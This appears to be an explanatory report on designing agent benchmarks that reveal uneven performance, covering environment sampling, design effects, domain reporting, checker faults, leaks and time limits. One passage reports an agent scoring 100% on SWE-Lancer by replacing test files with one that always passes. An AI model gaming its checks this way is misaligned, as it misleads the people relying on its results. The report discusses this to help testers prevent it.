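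These results support the view that agents are worse at work that requires judgment than at work with checkable answers, although two tasks aren't enough to show how much worse. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the more open-ended tests but said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

The available figures aren't enough to show how much of the remaining gap depends on who was timed doing the tasks, how messy the tasks are and how reliable the agents are. To separate these, a company could time both newcomers and its own staff on a sample of its internal tasks. It could then run one model on the original requests and on tidied versions with complete instructions, using the same graders for both.

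## How to design a benchmark that shows unevenness

A benchmark that covers too few environments can miss an agent's weak spots, and a fault in the benchmark can look like a weak spot in the agent. Testers can reduce both risks through how they sample environments, which ones they keep secret, how they group results and how they check the scoring. The number of environments often matters more than the number of tasks.

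### How many environments to sample

Suppose a tester plans a benchmark of 500 tasks. Putting 100 in each of five environments takes less work than spreading them across more environments, because building an environment usually takes much more work than adding a task to it. But tasks in one environment share tools, menus and data, so a single misunderstanding can make an agent fail many of them. Survey researchers face a similar problem when they interview many people from one neighbourhood, because neighbours tend to give similar answers.

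*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies a standard correction from survey research, which it credits to Kish (1965). If each environment has *B* tasks and the results of tasks in the same environment have a correlation of *ρ*, the design effect is approximately

*D = 1 + ρ(B − 1)*

*D* is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the average score. Dividing the number of tasks by *D* gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. The table assumes a correlation of 0.2 and a success rate of 60%.

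| | 5 environments, 100 tasks each | 100 environments, 5 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| Design effect | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Equivalent independent tasks | 24 | 278 |
| Standard error of the average | 10 points | 3 points |

Adding tasks to the same five environments hardly helps. Doubling the number of tasks from 500 to 1,000 raises the equivalent number of independent tasks only from 24.0 to 24.5.

The correlation measures unevenness because it equals the share of total variance that lies between environments. At a 60% success rate, a correlation of 0.2 means the agent's success rates in different environments have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. A tester needs more environments when an agent is more uneven.

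A tester who already has results can use them instead of assuming a correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula

*SE = √[SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]*

where *SE₀* is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of tasks, *sᵢ* is the score on task *i* and *s̄* is the average. The sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks in the same environment. If tasks in an environment tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

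More environments also give a better estimate of the unevenness itself. By the usual approximation, the standard error of that 22-point spread is about 8 points with five environments and 3 points with a hundred.

Spreading tasks across many environments, however, makes the score for each one less precise. With five tasks per environment, the standard error for each is 22 points, compared with 5 points with 100 tasks. A company that uses only five programs should test those five thoroughly, and it can ignore the design effect because it doesn't need to generalise to others. To compare domains, a benchmark could use ten environments per domain with five tasks each, which gives a standard error of about 9 points per domain.

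Realistic environments also take a lot of work to build. For *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services. To make them behave like the originals, they recorded real responses, wrote 328 tests and documented 65 quirks. The benchmark has 44 tasks in five services, and few testers could take the same care over a hundred services.

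### Withholding environments and changing one feature

To measure transfer, a developer has to withhold whole environments from training, along with near copies of them, such as the same shop with different products. Splitting tasks at random puts tasks from the same environments in both the training and test sets. The agents that Xi and colleagues trained improved far more in the environments they were trained in than in others, and a random split would not have shown that difference.

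A low score in an environment withheld from development may only mean that its tasks are harder. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes checkers, developed using tasks from two benchmarks and later tested on two others. Its agreement with the official verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.79 and 0.72 on the first pair but 0.47 and 0.55 on the second. Scores for the harness it was built on also fell, from 0.56 and 0.68 to 0.34 and 0.47, which suggests that the second pair was harder. The agent's improvement over that harness averaged 0.13 on the first pair and 0.10 on the second, so most of it carried over.

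Outside testers can't choose what a developer trains on, but they can keep new environments private, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with most of its games. The drawback is that other researchers can't inspect the tasks.

Changing one feature of a known task, as in the OpenAgent experiment, avoids most of the difficulty problem because the rest of the task stays the same. It can also show what caused a failure. In ClawsBench, Li and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without documentation for the services' commands. Agents without it made more than a thousand errors by inventing commands. Testing only without documentation would have confused the ability to do office work with knowledge of one set of commands. However, each variant needs its own runs and covers only a change the tester thought of.

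### Reporting by domain

To cover a wide range of domains in *OmniaBench* (2026), researchers at Huawei Cloud and Peking University used app stores, product documents and industry classifications to list 90 broad domains, which they divided into 354 narrower ones. An AI model then wrote simulated environments and tasks for these domains, and people reviewed them. The full set has 1,431 tasks, but the published scores, from June and July 2026, cover only the 644 hardest. For most tasks, an agent must meet every criterion to pass.

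The table groups the same results by intended user and by form of task. In the conversations, an AI model plays the user. Optimisation tasks are problems such as scheduling, and procedures have branches and repeated steps.

| Tasks passed (%) | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 58.5 | 57.1 | 56.8 | 56.5 | 42.7 |
| For businesses | 60.7 | 57.6 | 57.3 | 58.2 | 43.0 |
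| For consumers | 60.5 | 59.1 | 55.8 | 53.0 | 40.9 |
| For employees | 48.1 | 51.9 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Conversations (354 tasks) | 57.3 | 55.4 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| Single requests (200) | 60.5 | 59.0 | 69.0 | 64.5 | 27.5 |
| Optimisation (60) | 56.7 | 65.0 | 26.7 | 38.3 | 25.0 |
| Procedures (30) | 63.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

The form of the task mattered more than the kind of user it was for. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 have almost the same overall score, and they differ by less than six points for each kind of user. But Sol solved 39 of the 60 optimisation tasks, while GLM-5.2 solved 16. Doubao, from ByteDance, matched GPT-5.5 in conversations but solved less than half as many single requests. Doubao scored between 41% and 45% for all three kinds of user, so those scores don't show this gap.

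Rankings also differed across the broad domains. Among four models, GLM-5.2 did best in shopping and healthcare, Claude Opus 4.7 in productivity and navigation, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in travel and banking. But 644 tasks in 90 domains is only about seven per domain, which gives each score a standard error of about 18 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

The researchers also sorted the errors in Claude Opus 4.7's runs. Poor planning accounted for 36.7% and broken constraints for 16.5%. Another 31.0% came mainly from giving up early or not reflecting on results, while mistakes in tool calls were much less common. These figures cover only one model, so other models may fail for different reasons.

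OmniaBench leaves out real applications, graphical interfaces and human users. One AI model wrote the environments and tasks, and all the tools use the same call format, so the 354 narrow domains probably provide less independent evidence than 354 separately built environments would. Grading adds some uncertainty, since all five AI judges agreed on 86.3% of individual criteria. If disagreements were independent across criteria, the judges would agree on every criterion in only about a quarter of tasks with nine criteria, the average for the conversations.

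### Refreshing tasks from real use

A benchmark can cover many domains and still have tasks unlike those people give agents. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) built *REALCLAWBENCH* from 76,155 sessions in which employees of one organisation used tools through the OpenClaw harness. They ended up with only 281 tasks after removing automated messages and poor-quality records, rebuilding the files the agent had worked with, rewriting each request so that it made sense alone, and writing a program to check the result.

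The researchers checked whether this filtering had changed the mix of work, using a measure of difference between distributions that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The final tasks differed from the original sessions by less than 0.05 in task type, number of user messages, number of tools and number of tool calls. The researchers also compared the tasks with 11,638 later sessions that weren't used to build the benchmark. With a slightly different set of categories, RealClawBench differed from these later sessions by 0.12 and SWE-bench by 0.64.

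Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score in June, 65.8%. Its results in the five main categories ranged from 58.7% for fixing code to 70.1% for building projects. A smaller model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, was much more uneven, scoring 56.1% on questions about data and code but 25.1% on creating files. Because the categories follow actual use, an employer with similar work can use the average as it is, while scores from other benchmarks need to be weighted by use. But rare work gets little coverage, with only two or three tasks in some of the 31 subcategories.

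The filtering also removed work that may be especially hard for agents. The researchers dropped tasks that required subjective judgment, sessions without verifiable results, and many tasks that depended on private services or graphical programs. The remaining tasks can be easier or tidier within each category even if the mix of categories matches the original. The users were also all employees of the same organisation.

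New sessions can supply tasks that no model has trained on. Lv and colleagues repeated their process on later sessions and got 34 more tasks. All 14 models attempted both sets, which is necessary to tell a change in the tasks from a change in the models. GPT-5.5 trailed Opus 4.7 by less than one point on the old tasks but led it by almost ten on the new ones. That lead is about three of the 34 tasks, too few to establish a new ranking. Frequent updates therefore need a much larger supply of sessions, and someone has to check every new task for private information.

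### How faulty checkers create and hide gaps

Suppose an agent truly completes a share *p* of its tasks, and the checker accepts a share *a* of wrong results and rejects a share *b* of correct ones. The reported score is

*s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a*

If a checker has the same error rates in every domain, it makes real gaps look smaller. For example, if it passes 20% of failed attempts and rejects 10% of successful ones, an agent that succeeds at 80% of coding tasks and 30% of office tasks scores 76% and 41%, which shrinks a 50-point gap to 35 points. But if error rates differ between domains, equal performance can look uneven.

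*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers three questions: whether an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, whether a pass means that the agent succeeded, and whether the developers report the benchmark's weaknesses. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had problems with their tasks, seven with how they checked success, and all ten with their reporting.

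Some of these faults would create false differences between domains. In τ-bench, some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, and the checker passes the agent if the database stays unchanged. An agent that did nothing would pass these tasks, which made up 38% of the airline section but only 6% of the retail section, so it would appear much better at airline service. In OSWorld's Chrome section, changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks and lowered one agent's score by 28 points. A reader comparing sections could have mistaken this for a weakness at web browsing. These faults affected the 2025 versions, and OSWorld's maintainers have since fixed theirs.

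*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 15.3% of them, the agent had actually succeeded or the task was broken. The rate was 21.7% on WebArena and zero on WorkArena, which tests business software. At these rates, and with no other errors, an agent that succeeded at 60% of tasks in both would score 49% on WebArena and 60% on WorkArena. The real difference may be smaller, because the audit covered only 23 failures from WebArena and 24 from WorkArena. It also didn't look for failures that had been recorded as successes.

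Zhang and colleagues tested official checkers for faults in November 2026 by running deliberately flawed solutions through them. They removed a step from a correct solution, changed a value slightly, or submitted a run in which the agent did nothing. They also tried harmless variations that should pass. They confirmed faults in 27 of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, 57 of 146 from τ²-bench and 36 of 106 from the software test DeepSWE. More of the faults involved accepting wrong work than rejecting correct work. One checker for a data-processing task gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". In the airline section of τ²-bench, doing nothing still earned full marks on 23 tasks.

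A benchmark fault affects scores only if an agent's run triggers it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) replayed ten reference solutions to see whether two confirmed faults changed any verdicts, and neither did. But one of the faults couldn't have changed a verdict in this test, and reference solutions follow the intended route, so real agents might trigger faults more often.

Repairing a benchmark gives a direct measure of the effect. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although its developers had reviewed it extensively before release. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instructions and the checker disagreed. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed since release, such as a software package. In 29%, the environment was at fault, often because it had too little memory or time. (Some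 tasks had more than one problem.)

The repairs changed individual agents' scores by up to 12 points and their ranks by up to three places, but the overall order of the 19 agents stayed much the same. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained more than most, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the faults had hidden some of the stronger agents' advantage.

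*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) proposes automated audits before release to catch problems such as errors in the reference solutions. These audits can't catch changes that happen later, so Buchanan and colleagues recommend rerunning the reference solutions regularly and giving every repaired edition a version number. People still have to review the findings. Only 57% of the tasks their automated process flagged were eventually repaired, and it missed 29% of the repaired tasks.

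### Leaks, familiar formats and attempt budgets

Leaked tasks can make an agent look strong in one domain. If an agent would normally pass half of a set of coding tasks but has seen the answers to a fifth of them, its score rises to 60%. A leak can also happen during the test, when an agent with web access finds the answers online. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends blocking outside sites unless a task needs them, and in that case recording every page the agent consults.

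Agents sometimes have access to the checker. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on the software benchmark SWE-Lancer without solving any tasks, by replacing the test files with one that always passed. Testers can prevent this by running the checker on a separate machine that the agent can't change.

Training aimed at a benchmark's format, such as its style of request or kind of tool call, can have an effect similar to a leak's, even if every task is new. Testers can check for this by presenting some of the tasks in another format. Comparing OmniaBench's scores for conversations and single requests doesn't test for this, because the single requests are also longer and have more criteria. Doubao's large drop could therefore come from the format or from the harder tasks.

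Limits on time or attempts can create a gap between equally capable agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex harness than in a simpler one, Terminus-2. When Buchanan and colleagues gave the agents up to 32 times as much time, most of the gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex was mainly faster, which is useful, but the standard scores made it look much more capable. Similarly, tight time limits in one domain can make agents look less skilled there than they are.

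Longer time limits don't always raise scores much. On RealClawBench, the average score across models was 53.3% with a limit of five minutes, 55.8% with ten and 56.2% with fifteen. Even if every run stopped by the ten-minute limit had gone on to succeed, the fifteen-minute figure would have been at most 2.4 points higher. Testers can measure how much a limit affects scores by setting a long one, recording when each run finishes, and calculating the score at several earlier cutoffs.

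### A test for unfamiliar office software

Suppose a company wants to know whether an office agent can work with software it has never seen. The testers could ask several teams to write 40 small programs after the agent's release, each doing the job of a common office program. One might be an invoice ledger with its own menus and terms. Using several teams makes it less likely that all 40 programs share the same design conventions.

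Each new program has five tasks, which the agent also does with the same data in an imitation of the common program. Each of the 200 tasks therefore has two versions that differ only in the software. The testers run the agent on the new programs both with and without a manual. With three attempts at each task in each of the three conditions, the test takes 1,800 runs.

For each program, the testers calculate how far the agent's success rate falls when it moves from the common software to the new version. If these drops have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average drop has a standard error of 4.7 points with 40 programs and 13.4 points with five. An average drop of 15 points would be clear with 40 programs but could easily be chance with five.

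Before running the agent, the testers verify that the checkers work. Each checker compares the program's database before and after a run, including records that should not have changed. It must accept the reference solution and a correct solution that takes a different route, and reject a run that does nothing and a run that omits a single required step. Every reference solution must also finish well within the time limit.

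The new programs might be worse designed than the common ones. To measure this, the testers ask office workers who know the common programs to do a sample of the tasks in both versions. If the workers' success rate falls by 12 points and the agent's falls by 15, most of the agent's drop probably comes from the programs' design. If the workers' rate falls by only 2 points, the agent has a specific problem with new software.

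The manual helps show what kind of problem it is. The table gives made-up results for a case where the workers did almost equally well in both versions.

| Common program | New program with manual | New program without manual | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 50% | The agent can learn new software if it has instructions |
| 70% | 50% | 48% | The agent has trouble with new software even with instructions |
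| 45% | 43% | 42% | The agent is weak at the office work itself |

In the first case, the company could use the agent with new software as long as it supplied a manual. In the second, it should test the agent on each new program before relying on it. In the third, switching to different software would hardly help.

The testers keep the programs private, but the agent's developer may still see them during the test. To test the next agent, the testers write ten new programs and run both the old and new agents on them. If the new agent does better than the old one on the 40 earlier programs but not on the ten new ones, it has probably learned the earlier programs without getting better at learning software.
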